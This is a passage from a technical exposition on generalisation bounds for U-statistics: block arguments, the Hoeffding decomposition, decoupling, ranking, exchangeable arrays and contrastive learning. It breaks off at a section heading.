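Markov's inequality limits the probability that a positive random variable exceeds a given level to its expectation divided by that level. Applied to $e^{\lambda G}$ with the best choice, $\lambda=4q\varepsilon/B^2$, it gives

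$$\Pr\bigl(G\ge\mathbb E G_q+\varepsilon\bigr)\le\exp\left(-\frac{2q\varepsilon^2}{B^2}\right).$$

This inequality measures the deviation of $G$ from the expected gap of one block, which may be larger than the expectation of $G$ itself. The difference does not matter here, because $2\,\mathrm{Rad}_q(\mathcal F)$ bounds both. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f\in\mathcal F$ satisfies

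$$L(f)\le U_N(f)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_q(\mathcal F)+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2q}},\qquad q=\lfloor N/t\rfloor.$$

This is the standard bound with $q$, the number of disjoint tuples, in place of $n$. Both terms depend on $q$, although the empirical risk uses every tuple.

Applying McDiarmid's inequality directly to the points gave a confidence term that corresponds to $N/t^2$ independent examples. Averaging over disjoint blocks raises this number to about $N/t$, and Pitcan points out that blocks always give the smaller confidence term when only the function's range is known. The improvement is greater for larger tuples. With 1,000 points, tuples of ten and losses between 0 and 1, the 95 per cent confidence term falls from 0.39 to 0.12.

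We can evaluate the complexity on observed data by fixing one block, without looking at the values of the points, and computing its complexity over the signs only. The usual argument then changes the confidence term to $3B\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2q)}$. *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* instead averages the complexity over all pairings, which avoids choosing a block.

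### The coin example

For 100 coins and all their pairs, $q=50$, so a block has 50 disjoint pairs, each with its own sign. Multiplying both coins in a pair by the same sign gives two independent fair coins again. The signed average therefore has the same distribution as the average of 100 coins, and $\mathrm{Rad}_{50}(\mathcal F)=0.080$. The functions range from $-1$ to $1$, so $B=2$ and the 95 per cent confidence term is $2\sqrt{\log(20)/100}=0.346$. Adding this to twice the Rademacher complexity, 0.159, gives a full bound of 0.505.

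The true expected gap is 0.080, so the complexity term is twice as large as it needs to be. This factor of two comes entirely from symmetrisation, as it does for independent coins. Every block of 50 pairs contains each coin once, so every block has the same average, that of all 100 coins. The Jensen step is therefore an equality for these two functions, and discarding pairs across blocks adds no slack.

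For these functions, the count over points from the previous section gives a smaller confidence term, 0.245. Using blocks to bound the expected gap and the count over points to bound the deviation from it gives $0.159+0.245=0.404$, which equals the standard bound for 100 independent coins. More generally, if $t$ divides $N$ and changing one point changes a loss by at most $c$, the count over points gives a smaller confidence term than blocks whenever $c<B/\sqrt t$.

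### The bound for ranking

Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008), in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, applied this argument to learning to rank. Each of their data points consists of an item and a label, for example a document and its relevance to a search. A ranking rule takes two items without their labels and predicts which is better. Its risk is the probability that it puts two randomly drawn items in the wrong order. Its empirical risk, the share of training pairs that it orders wrongly, is a U-statistic with $t=2$.

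They study the rule $\hat r$ with the lowest empirical risk in a class $\mathcal R$. Their basic bound states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(\hat r)-\inf_{r\in\mathcal R}L(r)\le4\,\mathrm{Rad}_q(\mathcal F)+4\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N-1}},\qquad q=\lfloor N/2\rfloor,$$

where $\mathcal F$ contains the zero-one losses of the rules. The complexity term has a 4 instead of a 2 because the risk of the chosen rule can exceed that of the best one by up to twice the largest gap.

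The VC dimension $V$ of a class is the largest number of pairs that its rules can classify in every possible way. If $V$ is finite, the complexity is at most a constant times $\sqrt{V/N}$. The bound thus shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, although the empirical risk averages about $N^2/2$ comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues had already proved a similar result for items with two possible labels, but their bound was conditional on the sequence of labels.

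The published proof has an error in a constant. It symmetrises first and then applies McDiarmid's inequality to the signed average over $q$ pairs, with an exponent that assumes the average changes by at most $1/q$ when one pair and its sign change. But if a rule misorders the pair and the sign flips, the average changes by $2/q$. The theorem still holds, because one can apply the inequality to the block gaps before symmetrising, as in the derivation above. This also reduces the factor in front of the confidence term from 4 to 2, which lowers the term from 0.069 to 0.035 for 10,000 items and $\delta=0.05$.

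Clémençon, Bellet and Colin make the same count in their extension to larger tuples, where the order of the two steps matters more. For losses between $-b$ and $b$, they state a confidence term of $b\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/q}$, but the block argument gives $b\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/q}$.

The number of misordered pairs is hard to minimise directly, so practical methods replace it with a convex loss. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis show that the block argument also works for convex losses, because the transfer to one block does not depend on the form of the loss and the contraction lemma still applies inside the block. They apply the result to boosting, which combines many simple rules, and to kernel methods such as support vector machines.

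The representation is also useful without Rademacher complexity. *Randomized Pairwise Learning with Adaptive Sampling* (2025) uses it for pairs in a PAC-Bayes analysis, which bounds the average risk of a randomly chosen model.

### What the other blocks add

Since the proof ends with a single block, one might ask why training should use more than one. One could split the data into two halves, match them point by point, and train on only those $q$ pairs. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis note that all their basic bounds would remain true for this procedure. With 100 points, it computes 50 losses instead of 4,950.

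The advantage of using all tuples appears in the variance. For a fixed loss $f$ on pairs that ignores order, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of $f(Z_1,Z_2)$ and let

$$\zeta_1=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb E[f(Z_1,Z_2)\mid Z_1]\bigr).$$

The second quantity measures how much one point alone tells us about the loss. It is also the covariance between the losses on two pairs that share one point. A given pair shares one point with $2(N-2)$ other pairs and has no covariance with the pairs that share none. Adding up these contributions gives

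$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(U_N(f)\bigr)=\frac{\sigma^2+2(N-2)\zeta_1}{\binom N2},\qquad \mathrm{Var}\bigl(V(f)\bigr)=\frac{\sigma^2}{q}.$$

For large $N$, the variance of the U-statistic is close to $4\zeta_1/N$ and that of the block average is close to $2\sigma^2/N$. The U-statistic never has the larger variance because, by Jensen's inequality applied to the square, averaging over orderings cannot increase an expected squared error. The ratio of the block average's variance to the U-statistic's approaches $\sigma^2/(2\zeta_1)$, or $\sigma^2/(t\zeta_1)$ for tuples of size $t$, and depends on the function. The table compares three functions for a sample of 100 points.

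| Loss on a pair | Variance with one block of 50 pairs | Variance with all 4,950 pairs | Independent pairs with the same variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $(x+x')/2$, fair coins | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 50 |
| $(x-x')^2/2$, values uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.000194 | 0.000057 | 171 |
| $xx'$, fair coins | 0.0200 | 0.000202 | 4,950 |

The first row is the least favourable case from the discussion of effective sample size, and it is why the general bound cannot count more than $q$ examples. The second row is probably closer to an ordinary loss, where a single point gives some information about the loss but much also depends on its partner.

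Pitcan simulated the second function with 200,000 samples at each of several sample sizes. With 5,000 points, the U-statistic was within 0.0021 of its expectation in 95 per cent of samples, while Hoeffding's bound at $q$ gives 0.0136. For a single block of 2,500 pairs, a normal approximation gives about 0.0039. The U-statistic is therefore nearly twice as precise as one block, but the bound at $q$ cannot capture this improvement.

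The gap is much wider when knowing one point in a tuple does not change the expected loss. For the product $(x-\tfrac12)(x'-\tfrac12)$ of two uniform values, a block bound that also uses the variance was about 15 times too large with 50 points and about 100 times too large with 5,000. Bounds that use the smaller variance can give faster rates under extra conditions, but they need a different decomposition of the U-statistic.

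Using all tuples also removes the arbitrary choice of how to group the data. In the example with four coins showing $+1,+1,-1,-1$, the average product is 1 for one pairing and $-1$ for the other two. A procedure that trains on one pairing could select either of two opposite functions, depending on the order of the data.

An experiment by Hieu and Ledent suggests that reusing points can help neural networks too. They drew 100 disjoint contrastive tuples from MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and trained small two-layer networks on them from five random starting points. They then trained the same kind of network on tuples that reused those images, taking either random selections of increasing size or all valid tuples. These networks soon did better than those trained on the disjoint tuples, both on the contrastive loss and when a linear classifier used their representations to recognise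 digits. As the random selections grew, performance approached that of networks trained on all valid tuples. Lower variance of the empirical risk is a natural explanation, but the experiment does not separate it from other effects of showing a network more varied combinations of the same images.

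## Attaching the random signs to points instead of tuples

The block bound for all pairs of 100 points is the same as the bound for 50 independent pairs, whatever the loss. Another repair keeps the average over all pairs and attaches the random signs to the points, which are independent. Exchanging a single point can leave a pair with one real point and one ghost point, so the proof first splits each loss into a part that depends on single points and a part that depends only on their combination.

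### The Hoeffding decomposition

Let $f$ be a loss on pairs that ignores order. If it does not, the average of its two orders gives the same U-statistic. Define

$$f_1(z)=\mathbb E f(z,Z')-L(f),\qquad f_2(z,z')=f(z,z')-L(f)-f_1(z)-f_1(z').$$

The function $f_1$ measures how much knowing one point changes the expected loss, and $f_2$ is whatever the two points do not explain separately. Averaging over all pairs gives the Hoeffding decomposition, which Clémençon and colleagues use for ranking:

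$$U_N(f)=L(f)+\frac2N\sum_{i=1}^N f_1(Z_i)+W_N(f),\qquad W_N(f)=\frac1{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}f_2(Z_i,Z_j).$$

A U-statistic averages a function called its kernel. A kernel is degenerate if its expectation is zero whenever we hold one point fixed, and $f_2$ always has this property. The values of $f_2$ on the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(1,3)$ are therefore uncorrelated, because given point 1 they are independent and each has mean zero. The single-point part has variance $4\zeta_1/N$, where $\zeta_1$ is the variance of $f_1(Z)$. The remainder $W_N$ has variance $\mathrm{Var}(f_2)/\binom N2$, which falls much faster as $N$ grows.

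The table splits three kernels for a sample of 100 points.

| Kernel | $f_1(x)$ | $f_2(x,x')$ | Standard deviation, single-point part | Standard deviation, remainder |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| $(x+x')/2$, fair coins | $x/2$ | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| $(x-x')^2/2$, uniform between 0 and 1 | $(x-\frac12)^2/2-\frac1{24}$ | $-(x-\frac12)(x'-\frac12)$ | 0.0075 | 0.0012 |
| $xx'$, fair coins | 0 | $xx'$ | 0 | 0.014 |

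In the coin example, one sign per pair gave a bound of 0.016, which is below the expected gap of 0.080. If the class contains $xx'$ and $-xx'$ instead, the expected largest gap is 0.0097 and twice the complexity with 4,950 signs is 0.023, so the inequality holds. Its proof is still invalid because independent signs change the distribution of the average product. For 100 coins, that average can never fall below $-1/99$, but independent signs can take it down to $-1$.

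The inequality still holds because the covariances between overlapping pairs, which independent signs would remove, are already zero for a degenerate kernel. For small classes like these, overlap makes the inequality fail through the part of the kernel that depends on a single point.

That part is easy to symmetrise. It is an ordinary average of $N$ independent terms with mean zero, so each point gets one sign and the standard argument applies:

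$$\mathbb E\sup_f\Bigl(-\frac2N\sum_i f_1(Z_i)\Bigr)\le4\,\mathrm{Rad}_N(\mathcal F_1),\qquad \mathcal F_1=\{f_1:f\in\mathcal F\}.$$

For the averages of two coins, $f_1$ is $x/2$ or $-x/2$, and the bound is 0.159, the same as for 100 independent coins.

### Decoupling

The remainder is harder because each point appears in both arguments of $f_2$. Decoupling replaces the points in the second argument with an independent copy $Z'_1,\dots,Z'_N$ of the sample. Víctor de la Peña proved the basic inequality in 1992, and Miguel Arcones and Evarist Giné also used independent copies in their work on classes of U-statistics. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2019), in *Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays*, give a version from which it follows that

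$$\mathbb E\sup_f\Bigl|\sum_{i\ne j}f(Z_i,Z_j)\Bigr|\le12\,\mathbb E\sup_f\Bigl|\sum_{i\ne j}f(Z_i,Z'_j)\Bigr|.$$

The points must be i.i.d., the largest value of $|f|$ over the class must have a finite expectation, and a countable subclass must approximate the class pointwise. The two indices must also differ, as they do in a U-statistic. The kernel need not be degenerate.

Degenerate kernels allow a short proof with the constant 4.

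1. Toss a fair coin for each point to put it in group A or group B. An ordered pair has its first point in A and its second in B with probability $1/4$, so the full sum is four times the average, over all groupings, of the sum over such pairs.
2. By Jensen's inequality, the expected largest full sum is at most four times the expected largest sum over pairs from A to B.
3. The groups share no points, so replacing the points in B with their copies does not change the distribution.
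4. The missing pairs can now return to the sum. They have mean zero given the terms already there, and adding such terms cannot lower the expected supremum.

Next, hold the copies fixed. The sums $\sum_{j\ne i}f_2(Z_i,Z'_j)$ are independent for different $i$ and have mean zero, so standard symmetrisation attaches a sign $\sigma_i$ to each, at the cost of a factor of 2. Holding the original points and their signs fixed, we can do the same for the copies with new signs $\sigma'_j$. The result is

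$$\mathbb E\sup_f|W_N(f)|\le16\,\mathbb E\sup_f\Bigl|\frac1{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\sigma_i\sigma'_j f_2(Z_i,Z'_j)\Bigr|.$$

*Upgrading survival models with CARE* (2025) also decouples a degenerate kernel on pairs and then symmetrises twice. *Order-Explicit Linearization of High-Dimensional U-Statistics* (2024) symmetrises once for each of $t$ arguments, which introduces a factor of $2^t$. Clémençon and colleagues cite a factor of 4 for going directly from a degenerate kernel on pairs to products $\sigma_i\sigma_j$ of signs drawn from a single sequence.

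The constants matter at realistic sample sizes. For the two product functions and 100 coins, the right-hand side is about 0.10, ten times the true value. With the general decoupling constant of 12, it would be 0.31, worse than the 0.22 from blocks. With 1,000 coins, the three bounds are 0.010, 0.031 and 0.071, so the faster rate outweighs either constant.

Larger tuples make the general constant far worse. *Robust estimation of U-statistics* (2015) states it for a single kernel as

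$$C_t=2^t(t^t-1)\bigl((t-1)^{t-1}-1\bigr)\cdots3.$$

This is 12 for pairs, 624 for triplets and 318,240 for groups of four. A contrastive tuple with four negatives has $t=6$, which gives about $1.9\times10^{14}$.

### Rademacher chaos

A Rademacher chaos of order two is a sum of products of two random signs, with fixed coefficients. The $2N$ signs produce $N(N-1)$ products, which are uncorrelated but not independent. For example, the products $\sigma_1\sigma'_3$, $\sigma_1\sigma'_4$ and $\sigma_2\sigma'_3$ together determine $\sigma_2\sigma'_4$.

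Large values are therefore more common than in an ordinary signed sum. The probability of exceeding $s$ standard deviations can decay as slowly as $e^{-cs}$, instead of $e^{-cs^2}$, so the largest of $K$ such sums can grow like $\log K$ instead of $\sqrt{\log K}$.

This growth can break the tuple-sign inequality even for degenerate kernels. Let each of 100 points be a list of one million independent coins. For each position in the list, let the class contain the function that multiplies two points' coins at that position, and the negative of that function. The expected largest gap is about 0.23, but twice the complexity with 4,950 signs is at most 0.153 by Massart's lemma, so the inequality fails. For a fixed class, though, the remainder shrinks like $1/N$ and the single-point part like $1/\sqrt N$, so in large samples the error comes mainly from single points.

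### Larger tuples without decoupling

For tuples of size $t$, the decomposition has one part for each number of points $j$ from 1 to $t$. Minsker and Yao (2026) recall in *Deviation inequalities for U-processes of growing order, with applications to half-space depth* that the variance of part $j$ is at most $(t/N)^j$ times the variance of $f$. They study tuples whose size grows with the sample size. Random forests are one application, since each tree is trained on a subsample of the points.

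Minsker and Yao avoid decoupling because its constants depend so badly on $t$. They build on a 1994 method by Robert Sherman that symmetrises the degenerate parts directly. Let $\bar\zeta$ be the largest value of $\zeta_1$ in the class. In its informal version, their result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sup_f|U_N(f)-L(f)|\le(1+\varepsilon)\left[\mathbb E\sup_f\Bigl|\frac tN\sum_i f_1(Z_i)\Bigr|+t\sqrt{\frac{2\bar\zeta\log(2/\delta)}N}\right].$$

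Everything in the brackets comes from the single-point part, and we can make $\varepsilon$ arbitrarily small by taking $N$ large. The theorem requires bounded functions, a class of VC type, a tuple size that grows more slowly than $\sqrt N$, and $\log(2/\delta)\le cN/t^2$ for some constant $c$.

Since $t\zeta_1$ never exceeds the variance of a loss on one tuple, the last term is at most what $N/t$ independent tuples would give, and it is smaller if single points explain little of the loss. But this version gives no explicit values for $\varepsilon$ and $c$, so it describes large samples and does not provide a numerical guarantee for a particular sample.

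### Faster rates for ranking

The block bound for ranking shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. Clémençon and colleagues use the decomposition to improve this rate when the problem is not too noisy. Let $L^*$ be the lowest risk that any ranking rule can reach, and let $\Lambda(r)=L(r)-L^*$ be the excess risk of a rule $r$. They take the loss of $r$ on a pair, subtract the loss of an optimal rule on the same pair, and decompose the difference. With $h_r$ for its single-point part, their low-noise condition is

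$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(h_r(Z)\bigr)\le c\,\Lambda(r)^\alpha\quad\text{for every rule in the class},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

The condition always holds when $\alpha=0$. When $\alpha$ is larger, a nearly optimal rule is easy to compare with the optimal one, because the difference between their losses varies little.

A rough calculation gives the rate. Empirical risk minimisation can confuse a rule with the optimal one when its excess risk is no larger than the random error in the comparison, which is about $\sqrt{\Lambda^\alpha/N}$. Solving $\Lambda=\sqrt{\Lambda^\alpha/N}$ gives $\Lambda=N^{-1/(2-\alpha)}$. For a class with VC dimension $V$, their theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

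$$L(\hat r)-L^*\le2\Bigl(\inf_{r\in\mathcal R}L(r)-L^*\Bigr)+C\left(\frac{V\log(N/\delta)}N\right)^{1/(2-\alpha)}.$$

The proof also has to bound the remainder, which involves Rademacher chaos. For fixed $\delta$ the remainder is of order $V/N$, small enough to preserve even the fastest rate. The factor of 2 in front of the first term means the improvement is useful only if the class contains a nearly optimal rule.

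Suppose each item has a positive or negative label, and let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that item $x$ is positive. Clémençon and colleagues show that the low-noise condition holds if $\mathbb E|\eta(x)-\eta(X')|^{-\alpha}$ is bounded over all items $x$. If $\eta(X)$ has a bounded density, this is true for every $\alpha<1$, so the rate can come arbitrarily close to $1/N$, though the constant grows as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

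This result depends on using all pairs. A nearly optimal rule errs mostly on near-ties, where $\eta(x)$ and $\eta(x')$ are close. The loss on one such pair is hard to predict, but each item has few near-ties, so averaging over its possible partners leaves little variance. Training on disjoint pairs removes this averaging. Clémençon and colleagues point out that the same reasoning would then require $|\eta(x)-\eta(x')|$ to stay above a positive constant for any two different items, which restricts $\eta(X)$ to a discrete distribution.

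That comparison is somewhat unfair to disjoint pairs, because it requires them to reach the fastest rate. If the density of $\eta(X)$ is at most $B$, the probability of misordering a pair is at most $2Bs+\Lambda/s$ for any $s>0$. The first term covers pairs with $|\eta(x)-\eta(x')|\le s$, and the second covers the rest. Choosing the best $s$ gives a bound of order $\sqrt\Lambda$, which corresponds to $\alpha=1/2$ and a rate of $N^{-2/3}$. With 10,000 items, ignoring constants and logarithms, $N^{-1/2}$ is 0.01, $N^{-2/3}$ is 0.0022 and $1/N$ is 0.0001.

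### Tables of users and items

A recommender system may learn from a table of ratings with one row per user and one column per item. Ratings by the same user are dependent, and so are ratings of the same item. Chiang, Kato and Sasaki (2020), in *Inference for high-dimensional exchangeable arrays*, give data on books and their readers as an example. The usual model makes two assumptions. Relabelling the rows or the columns does not change the joint distribution (separate exchangeability), and groups of cells with no row or column in common are independent (dissociation). Each cell then has the form

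$$Y_{ij}=\tau(U_i,V_j,W_{ij}),$$

where all the variables on the right are independent and unobserved. They stand for the user, the item and whatever is peculiar to that one rating.

A U-statistic is the special case without $W_{ij}$, where both indices refer to the same sample and the kernel is known. It fits a triplet loss computed from photographs, because the photographs determine the loss. If people judge how similar two photographs are, each judgement adds its own randomness, and an array is the better model. Arrays also suit data from two different populations, such as users and items. The population risk $L(f)$ is then the expected loss for a new user and a new item.

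Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2018), in *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering*, symmetrise such tables by introducing independent copies of the unobserved variables. For a table with $N_1$ rows and $N_2$ columns, one can replace the row variables with ghosts, then the column variables, then the cell variables. Exchanging $U_i$ with its ghost reverses the change in the whole of row $i$ and leaves the other rows alone, so one sign per row is legitimate. The same reasoning gives one sign per column and one per cell:

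$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E\sup_f\Bigl(L(f)-\frac1{N_1N_2}\sum_{i,j}f(Y_{ij})\Bigr)\le{}&2\,\mathbb E\sup_f\frac1{N_1N_2}\sum_{i,j}\sigma_i f(Y_{ij})\\
&+2\,\mathbb E\sup_f\frac1{N_1N_2}\sum_{i,j}\sigma'_j f(Y_{ij})\\
&+2\,\mathbb E\sup_f\frac1{N_1N_2}\sum_{i,j}\sigma''_{ij}f(Y_{ij}).
\end{aligned}$$

An array with $k$ indices has one family of unobserved variables for every non-empty subset of the indices, so the bound has $2^k-1$ terms. Adding the month of the rating as a third index would give seven terms.

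For a finite class, Massart's lemma makes the three terms proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_1}$, $1/\sqrt{N_2}$ and $1/\sqrt{N_1N_2}$. With 10,000 users and 100 items, these rates add up to $0.01+0.1+0.001=0.111$, so one million ratings have the same complexity bound as about 81 independent ones.

Blocks give a slightly better bound here. Chen and Chiang (2026), in *Cross-Fitting-Free Debiased Machine Learning with Multiway Dependence*, describe Hoeffding's averaging as inapplicable to arrays, but they use a similar device, partitioning the table into groups of cells, such as diagonals, in which no two cells share a row or a column. The cells in each group are i.i.d., so applying Jensen's inequality to the group averages bounds the expected largest gap by $2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F)$, where $n$ is the smaller of $N_1$ and $N_2$. In the example, this bound uses 100 ratings instead of 81.

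Signs on rows and columns give a better bound than blocks when most of the variation lies along the longer side of the table. Suppose each rating equals the result of a fair coin flip made once for each user, and let the class contain the rating and its negative. The row term is then small because there are 10,000 users, and the column term is even smaller because the flips nearly cancel when averaged over users. The bound with signs is 0.019, compared with 0.159 from blocks and a true expected gap of 0.008.

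Recent work refines the treatment of the part of the loss that depends jointly on a row and a column. Chiang and colleagues argue that symmetrising the whole table at once gives the wrong order for degenerate parts, so they first decompose the array as Hoeffding did for U-statistics. *Maximal Inequalities for Separately Exchangeable Empirical Processes* (Chiang, 2025) then attaches the product of a row sign and a column sign to each cell of the joint part, which again produces a Rademacher chaos. Chen and Chiang's paper supersedes this work. In their bounds, the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate the class has exponent $k/2$ for a part that depends on $k$ indices, instead of the usual $1/2$, but that part shrinks like $n^{-k/2}$ in a table with $n$ units along each side. They also prove the first bounds for arrays with more than one index that tighten when the variance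 is small.

In some tables, such as those of trade flows between countries, the rows and columns represent the same units. Relabelling must then change rows and columns together, a weaker condition called joint exchangeability. Replacing one country's variable affects both a row and a column, so Davezies and colleagues need decoupling to prove their 2019 symmetrisation lemma. The lemma again has $2^k-1$ terms, but with larger constants that depend on $k$.

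In a statistical model of trade between 136 countries, they also found that allowing for dependence between any two flows that share a country made the 95 per cent confidence intervals 136 per cent wider on average than treating the flows as independent. Of the eight explanatory variables that were significant at the 0.1 per cent level under independence, only three remained so.

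## Tuples built from class labels

In the cases so far, any group of $t$ points, or any cell of a table, was a valid training example. In supervised contrastive learning, however, the anchor and the positive must come from the same class and the $k$ negatives from other classes, so the labels determine which tuples are valid. A bound for this setting therefore depends on how common each class is, as well as on $N$ and $k$.

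Let $\rho_c$ be the probability that a random point belongs to class $c$, for $c=1,\dots,C$. The population risk is an average over classes,

$$L(f)=\sum_{c=1}^C\rho_c\,L_c(f),$$

where $L_c(f)$ is the expected loss on a fresh tuple with its anchor and positive from class $c$ and its negatives from the other classes, in proportion to their probabilities.

### When whole tuples are independent

*A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora et al., 2019) laid the foundation for the theory. It assumes that the learner receives $n$ tuples drawn independently from a distribution over tuples, so the standard bound applies with $n$ as the sample size. According to Hieu and Ledent, the resulting bound shrinks like $\sqrt{k/n}$. *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning* (Lei et al., 2023) improved this to $1/\sqrt n$ with only a logarithmic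 dependence on $k$. *Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning* (Hieu et al., 2025) obtained a similar dependence for deep networks.

These rates count tuples. Each independent tuple uses $k+2$ new points, so $n$ tuples cost $N=n(k+2)$ points, and a rate in tuples becomes a rate in points when we put $n=N/(k+2)$:

$$\sqrt{\frac kn}=\sqrt{\frac{k(k+2)}N},\qquad\frac1{\sqrt n}=\sqrt{\frac{k+2}N}.$$

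The number of points needed for a given accuracy therefore grows like $k^2$ in the analysis by Arora and colleagues and like $k$ in later analyses. With eight negatives, each tuple contains ten points, so 1,000 independent tuples require 10,000 labelled points. This conversion from tuples to points does not work for tuples that reuse points.

The earlier analyses also use a slightly different population risk. Arora and colleagues draw the negatives from all classes, including the anchor's own. When a negative belongs to the anchor's class, which is called a class collision, training pushes apart two points that should be close together. Collisions are often unavoidable without labels, but labels make it possible to exclude them. Hieu and Ledent cite several experimental papers in which excluding them improved performance.

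Collisions can substantially raise the loss of even a perfect model. Suppose a model gives all points of a class the same vector and separates the classes so widely that a negative from another class adds almost nothing to the logistic loss. A colliding negative has the same vector as the positive and adds 1 inside the logarithm, so a tuple with $j$ collisions has loss $\log(1+j)$. With ten equally common classes and eight negatives drawn from all of them, the expected loss is 0.48, compared with practically zero if collisions are excluded.

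### Why a plain U-statistic does not fit

If we treat the loss as a function of $t=k+2$ points and average it over all tuples, as in ranking, most of the tuples are invalid. A random tuple is valid only if its first two points share a class and none of the other $k$ belongs to it, which has probability $\sum_c\rho_c^2(1-\rho_c)^k$. For $k=8$, this is 4.3 per cent with ten equal classes and 0.1 per cent with 1,000.

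If we set the loss of invalid tuples to zero, the average has expectation $\sum_c\rho_c^2(1-\rho_c)^kL_c(f)$, which gives the classes the wrong weights. If we knew the class probabilities, we could correct the weights by dividing each loss by $\rho_c(1-\rho_c)^k$, but for ten equally likely classes this multiplies the range of the loss by 23. A confidence term based on the range grows in proportion to it, so the 1,000 disjoint tuples in a pool of 10,000 points would give the same confidence term as about two tuples with the original range.

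The number of points in each class, $N_c$, is also random. A class with probability 0.001 has ten points on average in a sample of 10,000, with a standard deviation of about three, so the number of possible anchor-positive pairs varies widely from sample to sample. Hieu and Ledent handle this by first conditioning on $N_c$. The points in class $c$ are then independent draws from that class, and the remaining $N-N_c$ points are independent draws from the mixture of the other classes. Averaging the loss over all tuples with an anchor-positive pair from class $c$ and negatives from the other classes gives a two-sample U-statistic.

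### One estimate for each class

Their 2025 paper estimates the risk of each class separately and then combines the estimates:

$$\hat L_N(f)=\sum_{c=1}^C\frac{N_c}N\,U_c(f).$$

Here $U_c(f)$ is the average loss over all valid tuples with an anchor and positive from class $c$, or zero if there are none.

Hoeffding's representation applies to each $U_c$ with a small change. Put the class's points in some order and cut them into pairs, put the other points in some order and cut them into groups of $k$, and match pairs with groups until one side runs out. This gives

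$$q_c=\min\left(\left\lfloor\frac{N_c}2\right\rfloor,\left\lfloor\frac{N-N_c}k\right\rfloor\right)$$

disjoint tuples. Averaging over all orderings of both sets recovers $U_c$, so the block argument bounds the largest gap for class $c$ as if there were $q_c$ independent tuples.

To state the combined result, suppose the complexity of the losses on the $q_c$ disjoint tuples is at most $K_c/\sqrt{q_c}$ and that the losses lie between 0 and $B$. Let $\rho_{\min}$ and $\rho_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest class probabilities. If $\hat f$ minimises $\hat L_N$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

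$$L(\hat f)-\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}L(f)\le O\left(\sum_c\rho_c\frac{K_c}{\sqrt{\tilde N}}+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(C/\delta)}{\tilde N}}\right),\qquad\tilde N=N\min\left(\frac{\rho_{\min}}2,\frac{1-\rho_{\max}}k\right).$$

The effective sample size $\tilde N$ is roughly the number of disjoint tuples available for the class that has the fewest. The logarithm of $C$ appears because the bound must hold for all classes at once.

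For $N=10{,}000$, ten equal classes and $k=8$, the formula gives $10{,}000\times\min(0.05,\,0.1125)=500$. The number of anchor-positive pairs is the limit here, so using more negatives per tuple does not reduce $\tilde N$ until $k$ exceeds 18. For $C$ equal classes, $\tilde N$ is $N/(2C)$ as long as $k\le2(C-1)$. For larger $k$, the number of negatives becomes the limit, and $\tilde N$ falls roughly as $N/k$.

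If the rarest of the ten classes has a probability of 0.1 per cent, $\tilde N$ drops from 500 to 5. The bound becomes weak because it applies the accuracy of the worst class to every class, even though complete failure on the rarest class would raise the population risk by at most $0.001B$.

Hieu and Ledent tested the dependence on $C$ and $k$ with artificial data. They generated equally common classes as Gaussian clusters in 128 dimensions and trained two-layer networks on $N^2$ tuples, enough to approximate the full average. They then used binary search to find the smallest $N$ for which the gap fell to 0.5, and averaged the result over five datasets. The required sample size grew linearly both when they raised the number of classes from 5 to 50 with $k=3$ and when they raised $k$ from 5 to 50 with five classes.

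The two series match the two cases of the formula, since pairs are the scarce resource throughout the first series and negatives are in the second once $k$ exceeds 8. The tests therefore support the scaling for equal classes, but they do not test the dependence on $\rho_{\min}$ because no class was rare.

### Letting rare classes be less accurate

The 2026 paper by Hieu and Ledent first improves the bound for the same estimator. It controls each class's error separately and weights these errors by class share, which replaces $1/\sqrt{\tilde N}$ with $\sum_c(N_c/N)/\sqrt{q_c}$.

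In the example with one class at 0.1 per cent, suppose the other nine share the rest equally. The rare class has about 5 disjoint tuples and a weight of 0.001, so it adds $0.001/\sqrt5=0.0004$. Each of the others has about 555 disjoint tuples and adds 0.0047. The sum is 0.043, which corresponds to 545 independent tuples instead of 5.

For a general bound, suppose that pairs are the scarce resource in every class, so that $q_c$ is about $N\rho_c/2$. Then

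$$\sum_c\rho_c\sqrt{\frac2{N\rho_c}}=\sqrt{\frac2N}\sum_c\sqrt{\rho_c}\le\sqrt{\frac{2C}N},$$

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The smallest class probability has disappeared. In classes so large that negatives are the limit, the corresponding term is of order $\sqrt{k/N}$.

There is one more source of error. The estimator weights each class by its observed share $N_c/N$ instead of $\rho_c$, and the absolute errors in these shares add up to something of order $\sqrt{C/N}$. Let $K$ be a worst-case version of the constants $K_c$. For a network with $W$ parameters and a fixed number of layers, $K$ grows roughly like $\sqrt W$. If no class has a probability above one half, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

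$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\bigl|\hat L_N(f)-L(f)\bigr|\le O\left(K\sqrt{\frac{\max(k,C)}N}+B\sqrt{\frac{\max(k,C)\log(C/\delta)}N}\right).$$

The theorem requires $N\ge6(k+1)^2\log(3C/\delta)$, which is about 3,100 points for ten classes, eight negatives and $\delta=0.05$. Another version allows a class to have probability above one half and replaces $k$ with $k/(1-\rho_{\max})$.

The bound is still much weaker when there are many classes. With 10,000 points and 1,000 equal classes, each class has about ten points, enough for five disjoint tuples. The full pool could supply 1,000 disjoint tuples, one for each class, since each class can contribute two points to its own tuple and eight to those of other classes. The proof can't use this larger number because it takes a separate supremum for each class. The worst-case function can therefore differ from class to class, although training returns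 one model for all of them.

### Blocks that span all classes

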